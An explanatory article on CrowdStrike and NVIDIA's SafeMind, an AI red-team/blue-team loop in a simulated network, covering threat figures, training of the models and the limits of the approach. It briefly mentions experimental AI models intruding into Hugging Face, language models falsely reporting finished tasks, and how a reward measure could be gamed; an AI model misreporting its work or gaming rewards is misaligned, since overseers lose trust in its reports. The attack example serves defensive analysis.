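# CrowdStrike SafeMind, the attack-and-defense AI system built with NVIDIA

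## What CrowdStrike and NVIDIA announced, and the problem it addresses

CrowdStrike SafeMind is a family of AI models, with the software that runs them, for defending computer networks. CrowdStrike, an American security company, announced it with the chipmaker NVIDIA on 1 September 2026 at Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's annual conference in Las Vegas. SafeMind launched with two models. Red Tempest looks for ways to break into a simulated copy of a company's network, and Blue Solano works on protections against the attacks that succeed. Software that CrowdStrike calls harnesses runs the two models in a loop, so that each new protection is tested against a new attack.

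Security staff have long worked roughly this way by hand. The two companies argue that AI can now do the whole round at machine speed, and that defenders need it to do so because attackers already have AI.

### The companies and the lab

CrowdStrike (2026) says in its launch release that three companies share the work. CrowdStrike builds the models and harnesses and supplies the training data, including records from its security sensors and material from fifteen years of responding to break-ins. NVIDIA is the "AI design partner", and the models start from Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, provides the cloud where the models train and run.

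NVIDIA is also a CrowdStrike customer. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called CrowdStrike "my No. 1 cybersecurity provider" on stage in Las Vegas (Alspach, 2026, *Jensen Huang*). CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said that the two teams had finished the work in "a number of months". The simulated network in NVIDIA's published test is based on NVIDIA's description of its own computing infrastructure. NVIDIA therefore reports the test results, provides the base model and buys CrowdStrike's products, which is relevant when judging those results.

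The models come from a new research group, the Cyber Superintelligence Lab, which CrowdStrike announced the same day. Bartley Richardson, the company's chief AI and autonomous systems officer, leads it. Its staff are AI researchers, "offensive operators" (people who break into systems with permission) and incident responders. In the launch release, CrowdStrike claimed large gains over general-purpose models in detection, speed and cost. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab* (2026) pointed out that the release didn't name those models or describe the method.

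### Sensors, rules, agents

A company monitors thousands of machines by installing sensors, small programs that report which software started, which account logged in, and what connected to what. The stream of these records is called telemetry. CrowdStrike's sensors are part of Falcon, its main security platform, and cover laptops, cloud servers, and login systems. In the release that introduced the lab, CrowdStrike (2026) said this telemetry amounts to trillions of events a day.

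Nobody can read that much, so detection rules do most of the sifting. A detection rule is a stored query that raises an alert when telemetry matches a pattern of behavior. For example, a simple rule might look for a word processor that starts a command shell, since opening an ordinary document seldom causes that. If the pattern is too narrow, the rule misses an intruder who does things slightly differently, and if it is too broad, analysts get too many false alarms. CrowdStrike's threat hunters start with more than 14 million leads a day and send customers more than 36,000 notifications a year, according to ASIS International's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026). That is about one notification for every 140,000 leads.

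Organizations test whether their rules work by running authorized attacks, in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends. SafeMind uses agents for both teams. A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work toward a goal over many steps. The harness is the software around the model that makes this possible. It supplies tools and memory, sets permissions, carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Huang compared the model to a brain and the harness to an exoskeleton at the launch.

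Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers usually use them over the internet and have no access to their parameters. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further. NVIDIA says CrowdStrike built on Nemotron, which is open-weight, because it could train the model on its threat data without sending that data to an outside provider. CrowdStrike also calls Red Tempest and Blue Solano "frontier models", but it uses the term loosely, since both specialize in one field.

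### The cycle by hand

NVIDIA describes a traditional exercise in its technical account of the project. The red team carries out an attack, such as using a stolen password to get in and copy a customer database. The blue team reads through the telemetry to see what the sensors recorded and whether any detection rule fired. Detection engineers write a new rule or fix an old one, and the red team then repeats the attack to see if the rule catches it.

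Each of these steps ends with one group of people waiting for another. NVIDIA says these delays limit how many rounds a team can complete and how many variations of an attack it can try. This matters because a real intruder who finds one route blocked will look for another, while a red team booked for a few weeks can test only a handful. Many organizations probably do less than this. Jordan Hildebrand of World Wide Technology, a CrowdStrike partner, says in CRN's *CrowdStrike SafeMind Gives Frontier AI To Defenders* (2026) that a red team feeding a blue team is what should happen "in a perfect organization".

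SafeMind removes the waiting by sending the red agent's log of its own actions straight to the blue agent, along with the matching telemetry. The blue agent works out what the existing rules missed and writes candidate rules, which the harness tests. Then the attack runs again. The red agent receives the alerts it set off and looks for a way around them. The loop ends when it finds no further route through the simulated network. NVIDIA still wants human experts to choose the scenarios and control what happens with the finished rules.

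### Whether attackers gained more from AI

Kurtz told the Fal.Con audience that "the real gap that I saw was that the attackers had frontier AI" and defenders did not. He gave the example of a recent intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by experimental OpenAI models. Daniel Bernard, CrowdStrike's chief business officer, made the same argument in an interview with SiliconANGLE's video studio, saying that frontier models had "really benefited the adversary" (Villamil, 2026, *Frontier AI gap drives CrowdStrike SafeMind security models*).

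Taken literally, this is too strong, because defenders can buy frontier models too, and CrowdStrike advertises that its own harnesses run them. The argument is more convincing if it is about the work each side has to do rather than its access to models, and that version has independent support. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation for American policymakers, starts from the long-standing problem that an attacker needs only one weakness while a defender has to secure everything. AI shortens much of the attacker's work, such as scouting a target, finding flaws and deceiving staff. The defender's work is harder to shorten because installing a patch or responding to an incident takes coordination between teams, and a careless change can break the systems it was meant to protect. The experts therefore expect AI to favor attackers in the near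 term. They think the balance could later tip toward defenders, and the approaches they name include continuous AI-driven defense, which is roughly what SafeMind attempts.

There is also good evidence that the models themselves became much better at hacking in the spring of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. The research organization RAND had earlier found that AI gave people no statistically significant help with hacking tasks. But its June report, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

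### What the threat figures count

It is less clear how much of this has reached real attacks. At the launch, NVIDIA repeated CrowdStrike's figures that AI-enabled attacks had risen 89% in a year and that the fastest breakout time had reached 27 seconds. Breakout time is the interval between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to a second machine, known as lateral movement. It matters because an intruder confined to one laptop is a much smaller problem than one who has reached the servers.

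Both figures describe 2025 and come from CrowdStrike's annual threat report, published in February (CrowdStrike, 2026). The 27 seconds was the fastest breakout time recorded in a criminal intrusion. The average was 29 minutes, which CrowdStrike says was 65% faster than in 2024. The 89% refers to attacks by adversaries that use AI, and those attacks were not necessarily carried out by AI. *Autonomous red teaming debuts at CrowdStrike Fal.Con* (Villamil, 2026) reports that one analyst at the September conference summed up Kurtz's keynote as saying that breakout time no longer exists, while another, Krista Case, noted that attacks of this kind are not yet happening at scale.

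CrowdStrike sells defenses against the attacks it counts and chooses what to count, which matters when reading its August figures. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that 88% of the exploitation it saw in the first half of 2026 of flaws with public attack code came within 48 hours of that code's release. Leads triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by humans, although a lead is only activity that deserves a look. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that total intrusions rose by roughly 4%, compared with 27% the year before, even though CrowdStrike had started to include automated attacks that earlier editions left out. CrowdStrike attributes the small rise to adversaries running fewer and more complex campaigns.

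Kurtz gave the newest and most dramatic figure in a CNBC interview that aired on 2 December 2026, saying that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). "AI-assisted" could cover anything from a polished phishing email to a fully automated break-in. Kurtz also pointed to the company's record of growth in the interview.

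Measures from outside CrowdStrike are less alarming, though most are also older. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for signs that AI had changed cybercrime. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, they report little evidence of widespread technical disruption. Skilled criminals used chatbots much as other programmers do, to check errors and look up syntax, and beginners still got more from ready-made scripts than from chatbots. The clearest effects were in bot accounts and fraud. But the study left out state hackers and serious organized crime, the attackers a large company worries about most, and it appeared in March, before the new models.

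Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Most wanted help preparing attacks, especially writing malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used AI for lateral movement, the step that marks the end of breakout time. This makes it hard to attribute most of the fall in breakout times during 2025 to AI, though the evidence is not conclusive because the sample covers only one company's models and only accounts with enough detail to classify.

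Attackers have other ways to get faster. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business and a competitor of CrowdStrike, found that the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing access to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, attributes this to better cooperation, as the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original infection. Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

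The speed of attacks is real, and whatever its cause, it is a problem for defenders who take days to produce a new rule. The claim that AI is behind it was weak for 2025. It has become more plausible since April 2026, but most of the evidence from real networks since then comes from CrowdStrike itself.

### Longer lists for defenders

One complaint about the AI models available before SafeMind is that they add to defenders' work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber are very good at finding vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers in, but someone has to deal with each flaw they find. Bill Fryberger, who leads cybersecurity advisory work in the Americas for the consultancy EY, told CRN that these models had "just put more pressure on a defender" and that security analysts were already tired and behind on their patching. EY is a major CrowdStrike partner, so Fryberger has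 a reason to welcome SafeMind.

Organizations with less at stake in SafeMind describe the same pressure. Verizon reported in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that exploited flaws had become the most common way into a breached organization, at 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the survey's 19 years. Verizon advises security teams to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds flaws faster. Having AI write the patches does not yet solve this. After the Black Hat security conference in August, the research firm Forrester (2026) described tests by the software company 1Password in which only 26% of patches written by language models fully fixed the flaw without changing the program's intended behavior. More than half left some route of attack open, introduced a new flaw, or both.

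In NVIDIA's test, SafeMind's blue agent wrote detection rules, which do not fix the flawed software but can raise an alert when someone exploits the flaw. A team can deploy these rules while the patch is pending. By contrast, the first service CrowdStrike has sold based on SafeMind uses Red Tempest to review customers' code and list its vulnerabilities, according to the lab's page. This adds to the flaws that need patching.

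## The loop of attack and defense inside a simulated network

SafeMind's red agent actually carries out its attacks, trying one way in after another. On a company's working network, this could crash a server or expose customers' data, so SafeMind runs the agent against a digital twin, an isolated simulated copy of the network. On its lab page, CrowdStrike uses the older term "cyber range" for such environments.

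The trial that NVIDIA ran with CrowdStrike is the best guide to how the loop works, because NVIDIA has described it stage by stage.

### How NVIDIA's network became a simulation

NVIDIA first wrote a plain-language description of its accelerated computing infrastructure, the systems it builds around its AI chips. It sanitized the text, which normally means removing details that would help a real attacker. AI agents then helped turn the description into a working environment, isolated from the real network and fitted with Falcon sensors. NVIDIA says its security experts reviewed the environment and the planned attack paths for realism. Every attack and every test of a detection rule used the same environment, so one AI system cannot have done better than another because it had an easier network to defend.

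This approach lets a company commission a twin without handing over its passwords or its full network plans, but a written description leaves a lot out. A sentence such as "engineers log in through a gateway" does not specify which version of the gateway software is running, or which engineers kept administrator rights after changing jobs. Whoever builds the twin has to fill those gaps with plausible guesses, and intruders often depend on these details. Expert reviewers can spot a part of the twin that looks wrong more easily than they can notice that something is missing.

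NVIDIA does not give the number of machines in the twin or any measure of how closely it matches the original. Its technical account calls the twin a "representative environment". Its launch post makes the stronger claim that the digital twin was "validated against NVIDIA's real threat landscape". A review by experts supports the first description better than the second.

NVIDIA acknowledges that the twin also contained only limited benign traffic, such as the ordinary logins, file transfers and software updates that fill a real network. An attack therefore stands out more in the twin than it would in an office with thousands of employees.

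CrowdStrike's plan for customers is more ambitious. CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) reports the company as saying that the models attack and deploy protections inside a digital replica of an organization's own environment. In *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, Montenegro (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, considers this "enterprise clone" the most promising part of the announcement. He argues that providing proper context is usually the hard and expensive part of making an AI system's reasoning reliable, and that a digital twin is an efficient way to do it, "if it works as described". The term "digital twin" normally means a model that keeps updating from the real object. A fixed copy was the right choice for NVIDIA's trial, which needed fair comparisons, but a customer's copy would have to keep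 up with a network that changes every day. Neither company says in its launch material how often the copy would be updated.

### Execute and capture

The loop starts with an objective based on what real attackers want, such as a set of confidential files. The red harness chooses an attack path toward that objective and carries it out. The attack produces an action trace, which lists every step the agent took, and telemetry from the Falcon sensors.

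The red harness divides its work among three sub-agents named Recon, Assault and Compromise. NVIDIA doesn't explain the names, but they fit the usual order of an intrusion. Recon presumably surveys the network for machines, accounts and possible weaknesses. Assault would then try to gain access through one of those weaknesses, and Compromise would use that access to reach the objective. The launch post implies that the sub-agents ran on the Red Tempest model, although the technical account mentions only the harness.

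NVIDIA measured the red agent's progress by defining observable milestones along each attack path and checking them against the trace and the telemetry, rather than relying on the agent's own reports. This is a sensible precaution, since language models sometimes produce false reports of having finished a task.

At this stage, the agent may still pick a path that no real intruder would bother with, or fail for reasons unrelated to the network's defenses. In three of the eight live-fire runs in NVIDIA's trial, which tested existing rules against new attacks, the harness failed at some point. NVIDIA kept those runs because their telemetry was complete. The trial's sensors were on endpoints, meaning individual computers, so an attack step on a device without a sensor could appear only in the trace.

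### Process and reconstruct

The blue harness receives both records, along with background on the attack, information about the available data sources and guidance from CrowdStrike's detection engineers. It works out how much of the attack the telemetry shows and which existing rules fired, then lists the gaps.

NVIDIA distinguishes between detection gaps, where the sensors recorded a step but no rule matched it, and visibility gaps, where the sensors recorded nothing. A new rule can help with the first kind but not the second, because a rule is only a query over telemetry. A system that writes only rules can report a visibility gap, but the defender would need another sensor or data source to close it.

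The action trace shows the blue agent what the attacker did. In a real intrusion, defenders have to reconstruct this from the telemetry alone, often without knowing that there was an attack. The trace lets the agent write a rule quickly, but it also makes it easier to write one that depends on hindsight. The agent may connect two events because it knows that both belonged to the attack, even though they normally occur together for harmless reasons.

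### Generate and validate

The blue agent drafts rules from the list of gaps. The harness checks each rule and backtests it by running it over the recorded telemetry of the attack to see whether it would have fired. It sends failed rules back with an explanation so the agent can try again, and passes successful ones to the detection engine.

The weak point is that the agent writes the rule from the same recording that the backtest uses. A rule can pass by matching a detail specific to that attack and then miss the next attempt. The harness has checks to discourage this, but only testing the rule against a new attack can show whether they worked.

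A successful rule may detect an attack without preventing it. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, says in SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity gets its own model family* (2026) that the blue agent writes rules that "would have detected or prevented" the red agent's attack, but the rules in NVIDIA's trial only raised alerts. They didn't fix the weak password or careless permission that let the attacker in, and unless someone or something acts on the alert, the attacker still takes the files.

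CrowdStrike has since announced Agentic Adversary Emulation, a version of the loop with a wider choice of fixes. The product has been in early access since November, according to *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026). AJ Shipley, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, says there that it responds to an attack path with patches, configuration changes or, in some cases, new detections, and that Red Tempest then runs again to confirm that the fix worked. The product description in CrowdStrike's *Watch the Fal.Con Europe keynotes* (2026) includes the phrase "validates attack paths are closed". A patch or configuration change can literally close a path, but a detection rule cannot.

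### Retest, adapt and repeat

Once a rule is running, the red harness attacks again with the same objective. NVIDIA describes the new attack as "independently seeded". A seed is the number a computer uses to generate its random choices, so with a new seed the agent may take different steps. The resulting alerts help the red agent plan its next attempt, which produces a new trace and new telemetry for the blue side.

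NVIDIA says the offense searches "with full knowledge of the defense". Real intruders seldom have that knowledge, because they usually cannot see which of their actions raised an alert, so in this respect the test is harder on the defense than most real attacks. But if every new attempt only slightly rearranges the first, a narrow rule will keep succeeding and look better than it is.

NVIDIA's published figures show how many rules matched the recorded attack and how many then caught new attacks from the same family of scenarios. NVIDIA does not report how many rounds of adaptation the red agent went through, whether its later attacks were harder to catch, or whether the loop ever reached its stopping point. The figures are evidence that the system can write rules that work on new attacks, but they provide little information about the repeated contest, which is the more original part of the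 design.

### An invented example over two rounds

Suppose a manufacturer wants to protect its design files and has a twin of its network. The red agent starts with an ordinary employee's account. Its goal is to copy the files to a machine outside the company.

In the first round, the agent finds that the employee's account can log in to a server where the company assembles its software. A password for the file store is saved on that server. The agent reads the password, opens the file store and copies the designs out, and none of this triggers a detection rule.

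The blue agent compares the trace with the telemetry. The sensors recorded the login and the reading of the saved password, so missing that part of the attack is a gap in detection. The file store has no sensor, so the last part of the attack left no telemetry, and a person will have to deal with that gap in visibility. The agent drafts a rule that looks for this employee's account on this server, but the harness rejects it because another intruder could use a different account. The second draft looks for any program except the usual one reading a saved password shortly after a person logs in. It matches the recording, and the harness deploys it.

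In the second round, the red agent happens to begin with the same route, and this time the rule fires. The agent learns from the alert that reading the password gave it away. It goes back to its survey of the network and finds that the company's nightly backups contain copies of the same files, and that the employee's account can open them. It takes the designs from the backups without touching the saved password, so the rule doesn't fire.

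The first rule worked as intended, but it covered only one of the two routes to the files, so the designs were no safer. The blue agent now writes a rule that flags accounts reading an unusually large amount of backup data, and this rule also passes its backtest. On the real network it might go off every night, because the staff who test the backups also read them in bulk. A twin with little ordinary activity would not reveal these false alarms. Instead of adding a detection rule, it is probably better to change the network by removing the employee's access to the backups.

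### Two meanings of "co-evolution"

Both companies describe this back-and-forth as "co-evolution", but they use the word for two different processes.

In the process that NVIDIA documents, only the set of deployed rules and the agents' context change from one round to the next. Context is the text a model receives along with its task, such as a list of the alerts from the last attack. The model's weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, stay the same. The red agent in the example does better in the second round because it has more information, and deleting that information would undo the improvement.

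The other meaning is that the models themselves improve. In its launch release, CrowdStrike says the harnesses form a system that "continuously pits the models against each other to improve", and Kurtz adds that SafeMind "gets smarter with every cycle". Techzine's *CrowdStrike pits offensive and defensive AI against each other* took this to mean that the models evolve together. CrowdStrike doesn't say in the release whether the loop changes the models' weights, or how often. Kurtz's statement fits either meaning, because a system that gains a good new rule in each round could also be called smarter.

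The best evidence that CrowdStrike intends to retrain the models comes from Bartley Richardson, the head of its AI lab. *CoreWeave and CrowdStrike rethink AI-native cybersecurity* (Gayton, 2026) quotes him explaining "adversarial co-evolution" at a conference in the fall. Richardson said CrowdStrike trains and steers offensive models to get around defenses, then trains the defensive models "to learn from those attacks". Kurtz made a related promise in November about Dreadnode, which tests AI systems for weaknesses and which CrowdStrike has agreed to buy. Alspach reports Kurtz saying that what Dreadnode's technology learns "will make SafeMind's model even stronger".

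These statements make it likely that attacks from the loop will be used in training at some point, if they are not already, but they include no schedule. NVIDIA has described the training in its trial as using prepared examples and synthetic logs, and did not mention attacks from the loop. Neither company has published a comparison of Red Tempest or Blue Solano before and after training on those attacks, which would be much stronger evidence.

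An engineer can read a detection rule, test it and delete it if it causes trouble. The loop's findings in one customer's twin stay with that customer unless CrowdStrike copies the rules to others. Retraining the model could spread those lessons to all customers, including lessons too general to write as a rule. But nobody can inspect a change in a model's weights as they can a rule, and the new model may be worse at some tasks the old one did well, so CrowdStrike would have to test it again. Customers would also want to know whether attacks on a copy of their network had become training data.

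### When the loop stops

NVIDIA gives two similar descriptions of when the loop stops. In one, the red harness keeps going until it "finds no further viable route within the representative environment", a search result that someone can check by reading the logs. In the other, the loop continues until "no further viable path remains within the modeled environment". This is a stronger claim about the network itself, and a failed search cannot establish it. Accounts of the launch tend to use the stronger claim and leave out that it applies only to the modeled environment. Villamil writes that the cycle repeats until no attack paths remain, and NVIDIA's own launch post says the process hardens the customer's environment "until attacks are unsuccessful".

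NVIDIA does not define "viable", but since its blue agent wrote detection rules, it probably means an attack path that reaches its objective without setting off an alert. By that definition, an attack that steals every file and triggers an alert at the last moment no longer counts as viable. Whether the company is any safer depends on how early the alert comes and how quickly someone responds.

Even with a clear definition, the result is about one attacker in one model of the network. The red agent cannot find a path through a machine that is missing from the twin. These gaps are more serious because the missing machines are unlikely to be a random sample. If nobody remembered an old test server when describing the network, probably nobody has installed a sensor on it or updated its software either. CrowdStrike could fill in much of a customer's twin from its own sensor data, but that data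 is thinnest for machines without sensors.

If the twin's configuration is outdated, the loop can miss real attack paths or pursue ones that no longer exist. Suppose the twin is a copy of Monday's network, and on Wednesday an administrator gives a supplier temporary access. The loop may finish on Thursday with no path left in the twin, while the real network has a new one. If the administrator had instead revoked a risky permission on Wednesday, the red agent would spend Thursday exploiting access that has already been removed. Missing a path is the more serious error because it gives the company false confidence, while pursuing a closed one only wastes time.

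The strength of the red agent matters just as much, since a weak attacker will get stuck even on a badly defended network. An agent may also miss a route in one attempt and find it in the next by chance. Suppose it has a 5% chance of finding a certain route in each independent attempt. The probability that it misses the route 20 times in a row is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. After 60 attempts, it is still about 5%. A report that the agent found nothing therefore means little without the number of attempts, which should exclude any where the harness crashed.

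The agent's objective also limits the search, because an agent trying to steal files has no reason to look for ways to destroy them. NVIDIA's trial covered one family of scenarios, so even a complete search would have left other kinds of attack untested. A real intruder may have a different goal from the agent in the twin, or a better model.

Before relying on the red agent's failure to find anything, a customer could test the agent by planting a known weakness in the twin and seeing whether the agent discovers it. The customer could also try other attackers, which should be possible because CrowdStrike says its harnesses also work with frontier and open-source models. If several different models fail where Red Tempest failed, the result is stronger evidence, although they may all miss the same weaknesses. NVIDIA reports neither kind of test. *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA Launch Dual-Use Cybersecurity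 AI* (Mboizi, 2026) says SafeMind's value to companies will depend partly on its performance outside CrowdStrike's own evaluations. The quality of the attacker is also among the most important factors in that value.

The paths the agent finds are more reliable evidence than its failure to find others. When it reaches the design files through the backups, an engineer can check within minutes whether the same permission exists on the real network.

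## How the two models are trained

CrowdStrike says it built both SafeMind models on NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. This saved most of the work, because a security model needs language, programming and ordinary reasoning, which take trillions of words of text to learn. CrowdStrike then applied post-training, which adapts an existing model to a particular field. NVIDIA has published a fairly detailed account of the post-training for the model that writes detection rules, but almost nothing is public about how CrowdStrike trained Red Tempest.

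### The Nemotron models

The defensive side of SafeMind uses two models, Nemotron 3 Super and the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra. NVIDIA describes them in the technical reports *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| | Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 120.6 billion | 550 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 12.7 billion | 55 billion |
| Layers | 88 | 108 |
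| Text in the original training | 25 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
| Longest context | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Role in NVIDIA's trial | Writing and repairing detection rules | Planning and using tools |

Both models use a design called mixture of experts. Each expert layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, and the model selects 22 of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Each model therefore uses only about a tenth of its parameters on each token and needs much less computation than its full size suggests, although the computers running it still have to hold all the parameters in memory.

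Most language models need a lot of computation and memory for long inputs because their attention layers compare each new token with every earlier one and keep a record that grows with the text. Nemotron mostly uses Mamba layers instead, which keep a summary of fixed size. Because a summary can lose details, Nemotron also has a few attention layers that can reach any part of the text. This suits an agent that has to connect a login at the start of a long log with a copied file near the end. In NVIDIA's tests, Super produced text up to 2.2 times as fast as GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model of similar size, with comparable accuracy.

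NVIDIA (2026) released Ultra on 4 June under version 1.1 of OpenMDW, a permissive license written for AI models. It has published the weights, the training recipe and training data for both models. NVIDIA had promised more than 10 trillion tokens of data in the family's white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). At the SafeMind launch, Huang described Nemotron as "completely free".

### Why a security company wants open weights

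The main attraction of open weights is that they keep threat data away from outside AI developers, which matters a great deal when the data may describe customers' networks and break-ins. But the data may still leave CrowdStrike's own computers, because the training runs in CoreWeave's cloud.

CrowdStrike gave other reasons in July, when it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that promotes open models and tools for security. CrowdStrike (2026) said that systems working at global scale need models the company can fine-tune for particular tasks and run at a reasonable cost.

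Open weights also let a company update a model's knowledge. Super's original training data ends in June 2025, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an overview of the model from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Attackers have changed their methods since then. Organizations that could not afford to build Super themselves can still retrain it. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes adapting Super with about 712 million tokens, including Welsh legislation and records of the Welsh parliament. NVIDIA's original training used about 35,000 times as much text.

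The drawback of adapting a model is that its owner has to maintain it. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, already describes a successor to Super. To switch to a new model, CrowdStrike would have to repeat the post-training and testing, because it cannot simply copy over its changes to the old model's weights.

NVIDIA also argues that in security, "the ability to inspect what's defending matters". CrowdStrike can examine the published training data, measure activity inside the model and keep using a version it has tested, although nobody can work out what the model will do by reading its 120 billion parameters. A company that uses a closed model over the internet has much less control over these things. CrowdStrike's customers benefit less than CrowdStrike does because it restricts access to the finished models.

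### CrowdStrike's data and its customers' consent

The CrowdStrike launch release names four kinds of training data:

- telemetry from Falcon sensors
- threat intelligence, the company's research on attackers and their methods
- notes from Falcon Complete, a service in which CrowdStrike's staff monitor customers' systems and respond to attacks
- fifteen years of incident response

Telemetry is by far the largest of these, but the analysts' conclusions may be more valuable. An analyst's verdict shows whether someone who opened a file store at 3 a.m. was an intruder or an administrator working late, which the record alone does not show. CrowdStrike makes this point in the release about its lab, saying "Volume alone does not teach defense to be right." It also says there that analysts label every signal. This cannot mean every event, since the sensors produce trillions a day, and the release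 does not give the number of labeled examples.

CrowdStrike has not disclosed how much of each kind of data it used, which years or customers the data came from, or how it selected the examples. It also has not said which data it used for Red Tempest and which for Blue Solano. This makes it hard to judge how much the models benefit from the data advantage CrowdStrike claims.

Whether customers agreed to this use depends on their contracts. The standard terms that CrowdStrike had online in July 2026 let it use the data it collects to improve and develop its products, provided it does not identify a customer to other customers. Training a security model plausibly falls under that permission, but the terms do not mention AI training. Under the same terms, CrowdStrike treats information about attackers and technical records, such as which commands and processes ran, as confidential customer data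 only if they identify the customer or contain personal data.

Under the same terms, CrowdStrike owns the techniques, know-how and information about attackers that it develops during incident response, but not the customer's confidential information. Some customers have separate contracts, which may be stricter. CrowdStrike's launch material does not mention asking customers for specific consent or letting them opt out.

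Language models can reproduce pieces of their training data. To keep its promise not to identify customers, CrowdStrike would need to remove names, addresses and similar details before training. It says it did this for an earlier model.

### The earlier query-writing model

A model that writes detection rules has to be good at writing queries. *CrowdStrike's Journey in Customizing NVIDIA Nemotron Models for Peak Accuracy and Performance* (Croitoru, Chau and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns plain-English requests into CrowdStrike Query Language, which analysts use to search Falcon's data.

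The team had millions of queries from the company's own analysts but no plain-English versions of them. It first removed near-duplicates by comparing the queries' logical structure, so queries that differed only in ID numbers or column order counted as the same. It also replaced machine names and network addresses with realistic fakes. Two language models then wrote a matching question for each query, and another model checked their work.

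CrowdStrike fine-tuned an older Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters on these pairs. The share of its queries that would run rose from 58% to 96%, slightly above the 94% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, a query that runs can still find the wrong events. On a five-point scale for how well queries matched the request, the fine-tuned model scored only 2.50, compared with 2.35 for Claude and 1.46 before fine-tuning. CrowdStrike repeated the 96% figure when it joined the alliance in July but did not mention the 2.50 score.

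### Ultra plans, Super writes

In the trial that NVIDIA documented, Ultra managed the defensive work. It reconstructed the attack, planned how to detect it and called the tools. A post-trained version of Super wrote and repaired the rules.

A long investigation fills the planner's context with logs and failed attempts, and this division keeps the irrelevant ones away from the model writing the rule. Super also takes less compute to run, with less than a quarter of Ultra's active parameters, and CrowdStrike can retrain it without changing the planner. But Super relies on Ultra's analysis of the attack, so if that analysis is wrong, Super may produce a well-written rule that detects the wrong behavior.

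NVIDIA says in its launch post that Blue Solano is based on Super and that a fine-tuned Super powers the system's rule generator. These are probably the same model or closely related, but NVIDIA does not say so. If they are the same, the model CrowdStrike sells as its defender specializes in writing rules, while an NVIDIA model does the planning. NVIDIA's account describes no security training for Ultra.

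### Three stages of training

The rule writer is part of a project called NL2LogScale, short for "natural language to LogScale". LogScale is the engine that searches Falcon's logs. CrowdStrike started with Super and, according to NVIDIA, trained it in three stages.

The first was continual pretraining. The model predicts the next token of a text, as in its original training, but the texts are about cybersecurity. This teaches it the field's vocabulary and common methods of attack. The texts could have included CrowdStrike's threat intelligence and incident reports, but NVIDIA does not disclose their sources or the amount of text.

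The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. CrowdStrike used 9,349 examples. Some showed how to write a rule from a request, and others showed how to repair a faulty rule over several steps. A program generated 59 types of fault, such as a misspelled field name or a missing bracket. The examples included real error messages from LogScale, requests that Super had reworded, and reasoning that Ultra had written, which then went through a quality review.

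Even if every example had been a repair, there would have been only about 158 for each type of error. Small training sets are common at this stage because the model can already write code and only has to learn the particular task. CrowdStrike presents customer telemetry as its great advantage, but the description of this stage doesn't mention any.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The model received a request and wrote a query, which NVIDIA's NeMo Gym software ran in LogScale. The scores were "verifiable", meaning that a program calculated them from the query's results. If the query was invalid, the model had up to five attempts to fix it using LogScale's error message. If the query still failed, the model scored zero.

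NVIDIA does not say whether a query that needed five repairs could receive as high a reward as one that worked immediately. If it could, training did little to encourage the model to write correct queries on the first try.

### Scoring a query with F1

To score a valid query, the software ran it and a reference query on the same synthetic logs and compared the events they returned. The reward was their F1 score, a standard measure of overlap that combines two numbers. Precision, P, is the share of the model's results that the reference query also returned. Recall, R, is the share of the reference query's results that the model found. The formula is:

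F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference query returns 40 events and the model's query returns 50, with 30 in common, precision is 30/50, or 0.6, and recall is 30/40, or 0.75. F1 is then 0.9/1.35, or about 0.67. The score ranges from 0, when the two sets of results have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical.

An ordinary average of precision and recall would be easier to exploit than F1. If the logs held 10,000 events, a query that returned all of them would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.004. This useless query would score about 0.5 on the average and about 0.008 on F1.

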